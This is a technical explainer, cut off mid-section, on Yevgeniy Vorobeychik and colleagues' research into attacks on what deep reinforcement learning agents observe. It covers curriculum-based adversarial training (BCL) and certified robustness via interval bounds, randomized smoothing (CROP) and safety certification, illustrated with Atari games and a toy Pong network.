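# Yevgeniy Vorobeychik's work on robust and certified deep reinforcement learning

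## Attacks on what an agent observes, and three ways to test resistance

Yevgeniy Vorobeychik is a computer scientist who works on game theory, security and adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers fool learned systems. He came to St. Louis in 2018, according to Washington University in St. Louis' page *Yevgeniy Vorobeychik*. He has studied reinforcement learning agents whose observations an attacker can tamper with, working with Junlin Wu, who is in the same department, and others. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, Wu and Vorobeychik (2022) trained agents against gradually stronger attacks. Two more papers from 2022, one led by Fan Wu, compute limits on what an attacker can achieve, and a 2024 paper proves that a controller stays out of unsafe states.

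### Pong as a learning problem

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. A common testbed is the Atari game Pong, a simple version of table tennis. The game's state at each moment consists of the positions and speeds of the ball and the two paddles. The agent picks an action, such as moving its paddle up or down, and receives a reward of +1 for each point won and −1 for each point lost. A game runs to 21 points, so the agent's score, its total reward, ranges from −21 to 21. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes.

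Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agent only the last four screen frames as input, each converted to gray and reduced to 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. Their deep Q-network (DQN) uses these numbers to compute a Q-value for each action. A Q-value estimates the total future reward from taking that action now and playing well afterward, with each later reward discounted by a factor γ per step. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. The training algorithm compares the network's estimate for a move, Q(s, a), with r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward that followed plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action, and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference.

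Wu and Vorobeychik use two later refinements of DQN. Double DQN uses a second network to compute the target of that comparison, and dueling DQN splits each Q-value into the value of the state and the advantage of the action.

### The attack

An attacker can try to make a game-playing agent lose by altering the image it sees, without moving the ball or paddles in the game itself. At every step, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the observation s, so the policy acts on s + δ. The attacker chooses δ to make the agent's total reward as low as possible, but can't change any entry of s by more than a budget ε. For images, researchers write ε as a fraction of the brightness scale, so a budget of 1/255 lets the attacker shift each pixel by at most one gray level on a scale from 0 to 255.

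Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) worked out the theory of this setting in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. In their three-state example, the best policy without an attacker has a value of 100 in every state. An attacker who can make any state look like any other reduces that value to 0, because the agent then makes the wrong move every time. A policy that chooses its actions by coin toss has a value of 50 with or without an attacker, since it ignores what it observes. Zhang and colleagues also proved that under attack there may be no policy that is best in every state, because protecting one state can reduce the reward from another.

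A smaller version of Pong makes the arithmetic visible. Let the observation be two numbers, the height of the ball x₁ and the height of the agent's paddle x₂, and let the network be

Q(up) = 3x₁ + x₂ and Q(down) = x₁ + 3x₂.

With the ball at x₁ = 0.6 and the paddle at x₂ = 0.5, Q(up) is 2.3 and Q(down) is 2.1, so the paddle correctly moves up toward the ball. The gap between the two Q-values is 2(x₁ − x₂), or 0.2. The attacker's best plan is to show the ball lower by ε and the paddle higher by ε, which reduces the gap to 0.2 − 4ε. The gap reaches zero when ε is 0.05, about 13/255. If ε is smaller, the attacker can't change the move by altering the two numbers.

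The toy's margin of thirteen gray levels is fairly generous, and agents that play from real screens don't have it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the damage in a linear model grows with the number of inputs, because many tiny shifts add up to one large one. Pong has 28,224 inputs, compared with two in the toy. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that a budget of 0.001, too small to survive rounding to ordinary 8-bit pixels, often cut an Atari agent's performance by half or more, and that agents trained with DQN were more fragile than others. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an ordinary DQN's Pong score fell from a perfect 21 to −21 at a budget of 1/255.

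In the toy network an attacker can read the best perturbation off the weights. With a deep network the attacker follows the gradient, which gives the rate at which some loss changes with each input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues sets

δ = ε · sign(∇L),

which moves every input by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss L. Against a DQN the usual loss measures how far the Q-values on the altered observation have drifted from the action the agent originally preferred. For the toy network the signs come out as minus for the ball and plus for the paddle, so FGSM finds the exact worst case. Deep networks bend, and a direction that looks best at the start may stop being best partway. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied closely,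 therefore takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient at each, and clips the result back into the budget. FGSM is PGD with a single step of size ε.

### A failed attack, a certificate and a reachability proof

The simplest way to test a policy is to attack it and see whether its score falls. A drop shows that the policy is fragile, but a steady score may only mean that the attack was weak. If a tester attacks the toy policy at ε = 0.06, where it is definitely breakable, but uses random noise instead of a gradient-based attack, only one perturbation in 72 flips the move. After fifty tries, there is about an even chance that the tester has found none. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found a similar gap at full scale on Pong, where FGSM was orders of magnitude more effective than random noise.

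Stronger attacks narrow this gap but don't close it. Mądry and colleagues concede that one can never be sure an attack has found the worst perturbation. A network may also have obfuscated gradients, which are so flat or misleading that gradient attacks fail even though harmful perturbations exist. And the usual loss only pushes the agent off its preferred action, so the action it takes instead may not be a bad one. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained an agent for the game Freeway that scored 33.2 undisturbed and 33.4 under a PGD attack at 3/255. They took such cases as a sign that the attack was weak.

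A certificate is a computed guarantee that no perturbation within a stated budget can cause a stated failure, here a changed action. The method that requires the least computation is interval bound propagation, which replaces each input with the range of values the attacker could give it. It then works through the network layer by layer, computing the lowest and highest value of each unit given the ranges of its inputs. If the lowest possible Q(up) still exceeds the highest possible Q(down), no perturbation within the budget can make the agent switch from up to down. The calculation for the toy network is as follows.

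| Budget ε | Q(up) and Q(down) under the best attack | Interval for Q(up) | Interval for Q(down) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.26 and 2.14 | 2.22 to 2.38 | 2.02 to 2.18 | Safe, and certified |
| 0.04 | 2.22 and 2.18 | 2.14 to 2.46 | 1.94 to 2.26 | Safe, but not certified |
| 0.06 | 2.18 and 2.22 | 2.06 to 2.54 | 1.86 to 2.34 | The attack succeeds |

In the middle row, the intervals overlap even though the policy is safe. Q(up) falls as low as 2.14 when the attacker shows the ball at 0.56, and Q(down) rises as high as 2.26 when the attacker shows it at 0.64. No single input produces both values, but interval bounds don't account for which input produced each extreme. The intervals separate only when 8ε is less than 0.2, so ε must be below 0.025, or about 6/255. For ε between 0.025 and 0.05, the policy is safe but interval bounds cannot prove it.

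With two inputs and one layer, this is easy to fix by bounding the gap itself. In a deep network, the same loss of information happens at every hidden layer, so the bounds get looser and looser. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that computing exact answers is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. They add that certification methods accept looser bounds to get an answer in reasonable time.

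This caution makes certification sound, meaning that the procedure never declares an unsafe policy safe. When certification succeeds, it covers every attack within the budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) gives this as the reason to want certificates, because researchers have kept finding new attacks adapted to each empirical defense. If certification fails, the policy may be safe or unsafe.

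The certificate in the table covers one decision. It guarantees that the paddle moves up, but it doesn't show whether moving up was right or where the paddle will be ten steps later. Other certificates, built by smoothing or tree search, bound the reward of a whole game. A reachability proof covers a whole system over time. It computes the reachable set, which is all the states the system can be in after a given number of steps from a given set of starting states.

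In the toy example, now with nobody tampering, the ball flies level at height 0.6. The paddle starts anywhere between 0.40 and 0.50 and moves 0.04 per step. After one step it is between 0.44 and 0.54, after two between 0.48 and 0.58, and after three between 0.52 and 0.62. From the fourth step on it stays between 0.56 and 0.64, because a paddle that has overshot the ball turns back. If the paddle extends 0.05 to either side of its center, it meets every ball that takes four or more steps to arrive, wherever the paddle started in that range. Test games could not establish this, because there are infinitely many starting positions. The proof needs a model of how the ball and paddle move, and it holds for the real system only as far as the model does.

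### SA-DQN and RADIAL, the defenses of 2020 and 2021

When Wu and Vorobeychik began their work on training, the leading defenses were variants of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues describe this method as two opposing optimizations. The inner one looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer one adjusts the network's weights to reduce that worst-case loss. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version to cut a network's error rate on FGSM examples of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

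Applying the recipe directly to games did not work. When Zhang and colleagues trained a DQN on Pong with half of its frames under attack, its nominal reward (the score with no attack) fell to 10.1, and the agent still lost every point under PGD. Part of the difficulty is that a game agent generates its own training data, so if it plays badly under attack, it then learns from badly played games.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, SA-DQN, adds a penalty to ordinary DQN training. For each observation in a training batch, the algorithm looks for the perturbation within the budget that maximizes the value of some other action minus that of the preferred one. The penalty falls as the preferred action's lead under that perturbation grows, and stops falling once the lead reaches a small margin c. Their theory supports this approach by showing that the reward an attacker can take away is at most a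 constant times the largest change the attacker can cause in the policy's choice of actions.

The two ways to search for that perturbation are PGD and a convex relaxation, which is a bounding method in the same family as interval propagation but tighter. In Pong, the agents trained with each method both scored a perfect 21 under a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255. Zhang and colleagues then measured the share of each agent's actions that they could certify as unchangeable at that budget. It was 0% for the agent trained with PGD and 100% for the one trained with the relaxation. The PGD-trained agent may be just as robust, but its attack score isn't enough to tell.

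RADIAL, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, builds the bounds directly into the training loss:

L = κ · L_standard + (1 − κ) · L_adv.

The first term is the usual DQN loss. The second measures how badly the policy could do under attack, and κ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. In the version that worked best for DQN, L_adv multiplies two quantities for each action the agent did not take. One is how much worse that action is than the chosen one. The other is the overlap between the two actions' intervals, plus a safety margin of half the difference in their Q-values. At ε = 0.04 the toy intervals overlap by 0.12, the margin adds 0.1, and the actions differ by 0.2, so the penalty is 0.2 × 0.22 = 0.044. At ε = 0.01 the intervals are far enough apart that the penalty is zero. Overlap between two nearly equal actions adds almost no penalty, which is sensible because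 swapping them does little harm.

Interval bounds take little compute. Oikarinen and colleagues needed 17 hours of training, compared with 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware. But the bounds are loose, which inflates the training loss. If the toy budget is raised to 0.1, the intervals overlap by 0.6, while the best real attack puts the wrong action ahead by only 0.2. Most of the penalty then comes from combinations of inputs that no picture could contain, so training distorts the policy to resist impossible attacks. Wu and Vorobeychik give this as the reason RADIAL was confined to small budgets, and Oikarinen and colleagues trained their Atari agents at 1/255. However, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed with image classifiers that a suitable loss and a careful training schedule can produce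 networks with tight interval bounds.

Oikarinen and colleagues declined to call RADIAL a certified defense because training on bounds gives no guarantee for observations the agent has not yet seen. They also warned that the method covers only perturbations of limited size per pixel. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) supports the second warning, reporting that ordinary agents withstood changes in brightness, contrast and rotation better than agents trained with SA-DQN or RADIAL.

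Even within the per-pixel attack model, scores depended on how the attack was run. Against ten-step PGD at 5/255, five times the training budget, SA-DQN's score in Pong fell to −19.75, while the RADIAL-trained DQN kept a perfect 21. When Wu and Vorobeychik attacked RADIAL-DQN at the same budget with thirty steps instead of ten, it scored −17.7.

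## Training against gradually stronger attacks: the 2022 curriculum method

Wu and Vorobeychik wanted to train agents that withstand much larger attack budgets than RADIAL's could. They used curriculum learning, in which a learner sees easy examples before hard ones. Here, training gets harder as the attacker's budget rises in small steps. Training only once at each budget works very poorly for game-playing agents, probably because each run starts from the result of the last, so one bad run can spoil all the later ones. Their method, Bootstrapped Opportunistic Adversarial Curriculum Learning (BCL), trains several times at each budget, keeps the best result, and can skip budgets that the agent already withstands.

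### Climbing the ladder

BCL requires a sequence of increasing attack budgets and a model that already withstands the smallest one. In most of the Atari experiments, the starting model was a RADIAL-trained DQN, which withstands a budget of 3/255, and each budget was 1/255 larger than the last. BCL follows this procedure at each budget.

1. Train a copy of the best model so far for 4.5 million frames, while the budget rises smoothly from the previous rung's value to this one's.
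2. Attack the resulting model and score it. The score is its nominal reward plus the average of its rewards under attack at this rung and the one below.
3. Repeat from the same starting model, up to K times. After a minimum number of runs, stop early if a model has passed a preset threshold.
4. Keep the model with the highest score and choose the next rung.

The scoring rule favors models that still play well without an attack. A Pong model that scores 21 unattacked, 21 on the rung below and 15 on the current rung gets 21 + (21 + 15)/2 = 39. One that scores 12 unattacked and 20 on both rungs gets 12 + (20 + 20)/2 = 32. Wu and Vorobeychik considered this preference essential because models with high unattacked scores stayed more stable on later rungs.

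Changing K and the rule for choosing the next rung turns the same algorithm into four different methods.

| Method | Runs per rung | Rungs used |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training (AT) | 1 | Only the target budget |
| Naive curriculum | 1 | All, in order |
| BCL-C (conservative) | Always K | All, in order |
| BCL-MOS (maximum opportunistic skipping) | 1 to K | Skips to the lowest budget the model can't yet withstand |

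BCL-MOS uses minimum scores for each game to decide whether a model withstands an attack. In Pong, a model had to score at least 20 both with and without an attack. In RoadRunner, where good agents score above 40,000, it had to score at least 40,000 without an attack but only 12,000 under attack.

The repeated runs take a lot of computing time. Going from 3/255 to 25/255 in Pong requires 22 rungs, and BCL-C trains three times on each, for 66 runs in total. Each run takes about 12 hours on one graphics card (GPU), so training a single Pong agent takes about 792 GPU-hours, or 33 days on one card. BCL-MOS averaged 19.3 runs, or about 232 GPU-hours.

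### The attack used in training

BCL does not specify how to train for robustness within each run, and Wu and Vorobeychik tried two approaches. BCL-RADIAL uses RADIAL's loss with its interval bounds, which overstate the damage an attacker can do. The other approach, used in the variants with AT in their names, trains on specific perturbed screens, which can understate the damage because a worse perturbation may exist.

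To find those perturbations, Wu and Vorobeychik designed an attack that measures harm more directly than the usual one, which only pushes the agent off its preferred action. Double DQN already has two networks. The actor network picks the agent's move from the altered screen, and the target network judges how good that move is on the true screen. The attacker looks for the δ within the budget that minimizes

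softmax(Q_actor(s + δ)) · Q_target(s).

The softmax function converts the actor's Q-values into probabilities that vary smoothly with δ, so that a gradient with respect to δ can be computed. The sum of the target network's action values, weighted by these probabilities, is the expected value of the agent's next action.

Suppose the target network assigns values of 2.0 to moving up, 1.9 to staying put and 0 to moving down. One perturbation gives these moves probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0, and another gives them 0.3, 0 and 0.7. The usual attack selects the first because it leaves the least probability on the best move. But the agent then stays put, which is worth only 0.1 less than moving up. The new attack compares the average values, 1.91 and 0.6, and selects the second perturbation because its average is lower. That perturbation sends the paddle the wrong way.

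The training loss then penalizes the network if its Q-values on the altered screen differ from their targets. For the action the agent took, the target comes from the reward that followed. For the other actions, it is the network's own estimate on the unaltered screen.

Running many-step PGD for every frame would be slow, so Wu and Vorobeychik took one FGSM step from a random starting point within the budget. They also reused perturbations by saving them in the replay buffer, the store of past moves from which DQN draws its training batches. They cut the buffer from RADIAL's 200,000 entries to 50,000 so that perturbations computed for earlier versions of the network would drop out sooner.

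A combined method, BCL-RADIAL+AT, trains with RADIAL's loss against gradually stronger attacks until performance falls, then trains on perturbed screens for the last few increases in strength. The switch came at an attack strength of 13/255 in BankHeist and 12/255 in RoadRunner, with a target of 15/255 in both.

### Results on four Atari games

Wu and Vorobeychik tested the agents on Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner. For most methods, they trained three agents and reported the median one, averaging its reward over 20 games. Each agent faced four attacks, and the reported figure is the lowest of the four averages. The attacks were 30-step PGD, FGSM from a random start, and two versions of random-start FGSM that try 1,000 starts for each frame. One version uses the first start that changes the agent's action, and the other uses the start that leads to the action with the lowest Q-value.

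The table gives the rewards at the largest budget tested in each game.

| Method | Pong, 25/255 | Freeway, 20/255 | BankHeist, 15/255 | RoadRunner, 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | −21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 0 |
| RADIAL-DQN | −21.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Plain AT | −21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Naive curriculum, AT | −21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Naive curriculum, RADIAL | −21.0 | 18.0 | 9.0 | 6,350 |
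| BCL-C | 21.0 | 17.4 | 250.5 | 6,335 |
| BCL-MOS | 20.9 | 20.8 | 586.5 | 1,195 |
| BCL-RADIAL | −21.0 | 21.2 | 228.5 | 6,350 |
| BCL-RADIAL+AT | not trained | not trained | 961.5 | 25,325 |

In Pong, BCL-C and BCL-MOS win nearly every point at an attack budget where every competing method loses every point. In BankHeist and RoadRunner, the combined method scores far higher under attack and loses little reward without one. Its unattacked score is 1,215 in BankHeist, compared with 1,349.5 for RADIAL-DQN, and 42,490 in RoadRunner, compared with 44,595.

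However, Wu and Vorobeychik trained the combined method only once per game, starting from the median BCL-RADIAL agent. Scores varied a lot between repeated runs of the other methods. Three BCL-MOS agents scored 586.5, 470.5 and 113.0 in BankHeist at 15/255, so the combined method's single score of 961.5 could be partly due to luck.

Freeway shows the smallest gain. At 10/255 BCL-RADIAL scores 33.4 and SA-DQN 19.3, but at 20/255 the difference is only 1.2 points. Several different agents score between 21 and 22 in this game almost regardless of the budget. RADIAL-DQN, for instance, scores 21.9, 21.8 and 21.8 under the simplest random-start attack at 10/255, 15/255 and 20/255. These agents may be making the same move all the time, since a chicken that always walks forward still gets across fairly often. Such an agent would resist attacks only because it ignores the screen, which is not a useful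 kind of robustness. Wu and Vorobeychik left another game, CoinRun, out of their tests for a similar reason, because repeating a single action there earned about as much as a RADIAL-trained agent at any budget.

### FruitBot and Jumper

Wu and Vorobeychik also tried BCL with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains the policy directly rather than through Q-values. They used two games from Procgen, a collection with program-generated levels, so an agent can face levels it didn't see in training. They averaged results over 1,000 games and attacked only with 30-step PGD.

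| Method | FruitBot at 20/255, training levels | FruitBot at 20/255, evaluation levels | Jumper at 40/255, training levels | Jumper at 40/255, evaluation levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | −0.72 | −0.50 | 2.94 | 2.50 |
| Plain AT | 24.41 | 20.44 | 3.52 | 2.51 |
| BCL-MOS from ordinary PPO | 24.23 | 21.63 | 7.84 | 4.41 |

In FruitBot, plain adversarial training accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the curriculum adds little. In Jumper, the curriculum clearly matters. Wu and Vorobeychik wrote that it more than doubled the reward of ordinary PPO under attack, which is true on the training levels, but on the evaluation levels the increase was about 76%. There was less room for improvement there, since the same agent earned only 4.57 on those levels even without an attack.

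Skipping worked especially well in Jumper. Training against one budget often made the agent robust to much larger ones, so it reached 40/255 after only four training runs.

### Where the improvement comes from

In the Atari tests, Wu and Vorobeychik gave every method the same number of frames per run, but the number of runs varied. In Pong, plain adversarial training had one run and BCL-C had 66. Extra computation can't fully explain the differences in results, because the naive curriculum had 25 runs, more than BCL-MOS needed, and all three of the naive curriculum's repeats still scored −21 at 20/255.

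That comparison isn't quite fair either. The naive curriculum started from an ordinary DQN, while BCL started from a RADIAL agent that already withstood attacks of size 3/255, so some of BCL's lead in Pong may come from its better start. The weight κ on the ordinary loss also followed a different schedule.

A cleaner test compares the two curricula that use RADIAL's loss, which start from the same agent and use the same settings. In BankHeist at 10/255, three repeats of the naive version scored 1,243.0, 59.5 and 198.5, while the version with up to three runs per rung scored 1,223.5, 1,200.5 and 1,161.0. The best naive agent was as good as any of the BCL agents, so at this budget the extra runs seem to improve reliability more than the best score. The extra runs were mostly unnecessary in RoadRunner, where two of the three BCL-RADIAL repeats never had to retrain on any rung, and Wu and Vorobeychik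 counted the same two agents as naive-curriculum results.

Skipping saves about half of the computation. Across the four Atari games, training one agent per game took 213 runs with BCL-C and about 105 with BCL-MOS. The saving was 71% in Pong but only 44% in RoadRunner and 30% in BankHeist, so the paper's concluding claim of more than 50% in every environment is wrong. The saving varies partly because Wu and Vorobeychik kept the same reward threshold on every rung. As the budget grows and rewards fall, fewer models pass the threshold, so skipping becomes rare.

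BCL-MOS was often more robust than BCL-C and required less computation. Wu and Vorobeychik suggest that skipping may keep the network from overfitting to small perturbations. But in RoadRunner at 15/255, BCL-C scored 6,335 and BCL-MOS scored 1,195.

### Obfuscated gradients and stronger attackers

Wu and Vorobeychik used four attacks because they had found obfuscated gradients in agents trained with RADIAL's loss. One BCL-RADIAL agent scored 41,045 in RoadRunner under PGD at 15/255, exactly its score with no attack. A single FGSM step from a random start cut the score to 12,120, and the most harmful of 1,000 starts cut it to 6,350, a weakness that testing with PGD alone would have missed.

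The same problem also hindered training. The BCL-RADIAL agent in Pong had gradients close to zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based attacks could not produce useful training examples, and Wu and Vorobeychik could not continue with the combined method.

Random-start attacks don't replace PGD, however. A BCL-C agent in BankHeist scored above 1,100 under all three random-start attacks at 15/255 but only 250.5 under PGD, so taking the lowest of the four scores is sensible. By that measure the Pong result is fairly convincing, since two of the three BCL-C agents scored 21.0 under every attack at every budget tested.

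The best RoadRunner result is less certain. The combined agent scored 42,490 under PGD, again exactly its nominal reward, but 25,325 under the strongest random-start attack. Following its gradients still seems to miss harmful perturbations, so a better search might lower the score further.

Tuning an attack can also change the result. In tests on robot-control policies, *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026) found that a published attack kept improving until its step size reached five times the published value. Wu and Vorobeychik used a PGD step of 0.1 throughout. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, that is larger than even the 25/255 budget (about 0.098), so one step can move a pixel across half of its allowed range. Smaller steps might find perturbations that these steps skip. Wu and Vorobeychik also gave 1,000 random starts to the one-step attack but not to PGD. In a path-finding task with several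 agents, *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports that taking the worst of five PGD starts lowered success rates by 3 to 8 percentage points.

A more serious gap is that all four attacks choose perturbations one frame at a time. Even the attack that picks the action with the lowest Q-value relies on the agent's own estimate of what will follow. An attacker that planned ahead could accept a harmless-looking move now to draw the paddle into a corner where it can't reach the next ball.

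Learned adversaries can plan in this way because the attacker is itself a reinforcement learning agent whose reward is the victim's loss. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes two designs, each used to train a policy and its attacker in alternation. In SA-ATLA, the attacker learns to output the altered observation directly, which for an Atari screen means choosing thousands of pixel values. In PA-ATLA, the attacker learns only which action would hurt the victim most, and a targeted FGSM step then finds the perturbation that makes the victim choose that action. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), this smaller task makes learned attacks practical for Atari games. The paper also notes that the early defenses built without a planning attacker were not robust enough against stronger attacks.

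Running PGD for longer is no substitute for testing with a learned attacker. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) found that 50 PGD steps lowered the performance of robust Atari agents no further than ten did, so it added a learned attacker at budgets of 1/255 and 3/255. Wu and Vorobeychik released their trained models, so other researchers could test them against a learned attacker at 25/255, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

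### Later work

Other researchers have since used similar curricula for different problems. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) trains drones against PGD attacks with a rising budget. In *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025), Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto disturbed the actions of simulated walking robots instead of their observations. They compared a curriculum that raised the frequency of disturbances on a fixed schedule with one that adjusted it to the robot's performance. The adaptive version lost less nominal reward, which supports BCL's practice of checking a model before making its task harder.

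BCL's curriculum of pixel changes may not help when the environment itself changes. BCL trains against the same kind of bounded perturbation as RADIAL. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) found that RADIAL gave some protection against altered environments, though much less than a defense designed for them, and considerably reduced ordinary performance.

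In *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, Nie, Ji and colleagues (2023) reported a better result than BCL with a method called SortRL. Under the same four kinds of attack, their Freeway agent scored 27.2 at 20/255, compared with 21.2 for BCL-RADIAL. The BCL figure is identical to the one in the original BCL paper, so they appear to have reused the published number rather than tested BCL again.

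SortRL changes the network instead of the training attacks. Nie and colleagues used an architecture in which no action's score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. An attacker with budget ε can therefore lower the best action's score by at most ε and raise another's by at most ε. If the best action leads by more than 2ε (about 0.157 for ε = 20/255), no perturbation within the budget can change the agent's choice. The network learns to copy an ordinary trained agent's actions while widening that lead. The lead serves as a certificate for each decision, which a BCL agent's score does not.

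## Certificates against tampered observations

SortRL gets its certificates from an unusual network whose scores can't change quickly as the observation changes. An ordinary DQN has no useful limit of this kind, but averaging its output over random noise creates one. *CROP* (Fan Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) used this technique, called randomized smoothing, to certify game-playing agents. Vorobeychik was one of its six authors. CROP measures how much tampering agents trained by other methods provably withstand.

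### Averaging over random noise

A smoothed agent makes many copies of its observation and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel. It runs the Q-network on each copy and takes the action with the highest average Q-value. Fan Wu and colleagues used 10,000 copies for every move.

The result is a weighted average of Q-values over all possible pictures, with weights that form a bell curve centered on the picture the agent received. An attacker who shifts the picture slightly also shifts the bell curve slightly, so most of the weight stays where it was. If every Q-value lies between V_min and V_max, the average can change only by a limited amount.

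From this limit CROP computes a certified radius, a distance the attacker can move the observation without changing the action. Distance here means the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, not the largest change to any one pixel. Let p₁ and p₂ be the average Q-values of the best action and the runner-up, rescaled so that V_min becomes 0 and V_max becomes 1. The radius is

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

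where Φ⁻¹ converts a fraction into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve (0.5 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1). Moving the observation by a distance d changes σ · Φ⁻¹(p) by at most d for any action. To change the agent's choice, the attacker has to lower the best action and raise the runner-up until they meet, so d must be at least half the difference between them.

In the toy Pong network, the Q-values are 2.3 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, so p₁ is 0.575 and p₂ is 0.525. With σ = 0.1, the certified radius is about 0.006, although an attacker needs a distance of 0.07 to change the move. More noise increases the radius, but it also brings the two averages closer together, because CROP clips every Q-value to the range from V_min to V_max. With ten times as much noise, the radius is only about five times as large.

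The guarantee covers the smoothed agent, not the original one. It is also probabilistic, because CROP estimates the true averages from 10,000 copies. To account for sampling error, it subtracts a margin set at a 5% error level.

### Bounds on the reward of a whole game

CROP has two ways to bound total reward. The faster one adds noise once per move, plays 10,000 games and ranks their scores. In games of 500 moves, an attacker with budget ε per move can shift the full sequence of observations by at most ε√500. The median score under attack is then at least as high as the unattacked score at the percentile

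Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.5) − ε√500/σ).

For σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.005, the lower bound on the median score is about the 13th percentile of the scores in the noisy games. If 87% of those games end with at least 15 points, the attacker can't push the median below 15, apart from a small correction for sampling error. At larger ε, the percentile is so close to zero that 10,000 games are too few to estimate it, so CROP can't certify anything.

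Fan Wu and colleagues note that this bound does not cover an adaptive attacker, who chooses each perturbation in response to the game so far. Li and colleagues describe another smoothing certificate, from 2021, that does cover adaptive attackers. Its proof converts any such attacker into one that uses the whole budget at the start.

The slower method covers adaptive attackers. It computes a separate radius for each alternative action to find which actions an attacker with a given budget might be able to cause. It then plays out all of these actions at each move and takes the lowest total reward among the resulting games. This requires a fixed starting state and a game without randomness. The number of games can grow exponentially with their length, so Fan Wu and colleagues stopped at 200 moves in Atari games and 10 in CartPole (a pole-balancing task) and Highway (a driving simulation).

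The confidence also shrinks as the search grows. With a 5% chance of error at each state the attacker can affect, the probability that the whole certificate holds is guaranteed only to be at least 0.95 to the power of the number of such states. This bound falls below one half at 14 states. Fan Wu and colleagues answer that real attackers can usually tamper with only a few steps, but their threat model allows tampering at every step. A stricter error rate would be a better answer, since a rate of 0.00001 per state gives 95% confidence over 5,000 states and only about doubles the sampling margin.

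### What CROP measured

Fan Wu and colleagues certified agents from nine training methods. RADIAL had the strongest certificates in Freeway, and SA-DQN trained with the convex relaxation had the strongest in Pong. The agents' rewards under a ten-step PGD attack never fell below the certified bounds. Over a wide range of attack budgets, the rewards equaled the bounds, so the bounds could not have been higher in that range. Some agents that scored the same under attack had very different certificates.

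The certificates in Pong were small because most agents could tolerate noise with σ of only 0.01 to 0.03. With 10,000 samples, the radius can't exceed about 2.25σ, or 0.07 at the upper end of that range, however clearly the agent prefers its best action. Changing every pixel of one 84-by-84 frame by a single gray level moves it a distance of 84/255, or 0.33. So at these noise levels, CROP can't certify any Pong agent against an attack that can change every pixel by 1/255. Smoothing is better suited to attacks that change only a few pixels. Zhang and colleagues' convex relaxation, by contrast, had certified 100% of one agent's actions at the 1/255 budget.

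Freeway agents trained with RADIAL or SA-DQN lost no reward at σ = 4, four times the full brightness range of a pixel. As in the BCL tests, some of these agents may hardly use the screen, and an agent that ignores the screen would get a perfect certificate for every action.

In Pong, the radius was small while the ball moved toward the opponent and grew quickly as the ball came back toward the agent's paddle. So the actions an attacker could change most easily were often the ones that mattered least, and counting changed actions can overstate the harm.

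### Why safety needs its own certificate

Total reward measures consequences, but very different consequences can produce the same total. In the Highway simulation, for example, a car earns more for driving fast, staying in the right-hand lane and not crashing. Suppose a car earns up to 1 point per second for speed and loses 5 points in a crash. A certified reward of at least 4 over ten seconds is then consistent with either a slow, safe trip or nine seconds of fast driving followed by a crash.

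In *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022), Junlin Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik argue for treating efficiency and safety as separate goals. Attacks are rare, so a car should drive efficiently when nobody is tampering with its camera. During an attack, avoiding a crash matters far more than arriving on time. They therefore maximize ordinary reward subject to a safety constraint, and certify only the constraint.

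They also argue that safety can be defined only on the true state of the world. Whether two cars collide depends on their positions and speeds, and there is no practical way to write that condition in terms of pixels. A tampered image could show an empty road while the car is about to hit something.

Their policy therefore has two parts. A perception network g predicts the state, such as the positions of nearby cars, from the camera image. A second network chooses an action based on the predicted state. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik call this partially supervised reinforcement learning, because g can learn from the true state, which is available during training. On the road the policy gets only images, so an attacker who alters an image can make g predict the wrong state.

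### How TASC searches for a crash

The certification algorithm, TASC, starts from a known true state and a small budget ε. It works as follows.

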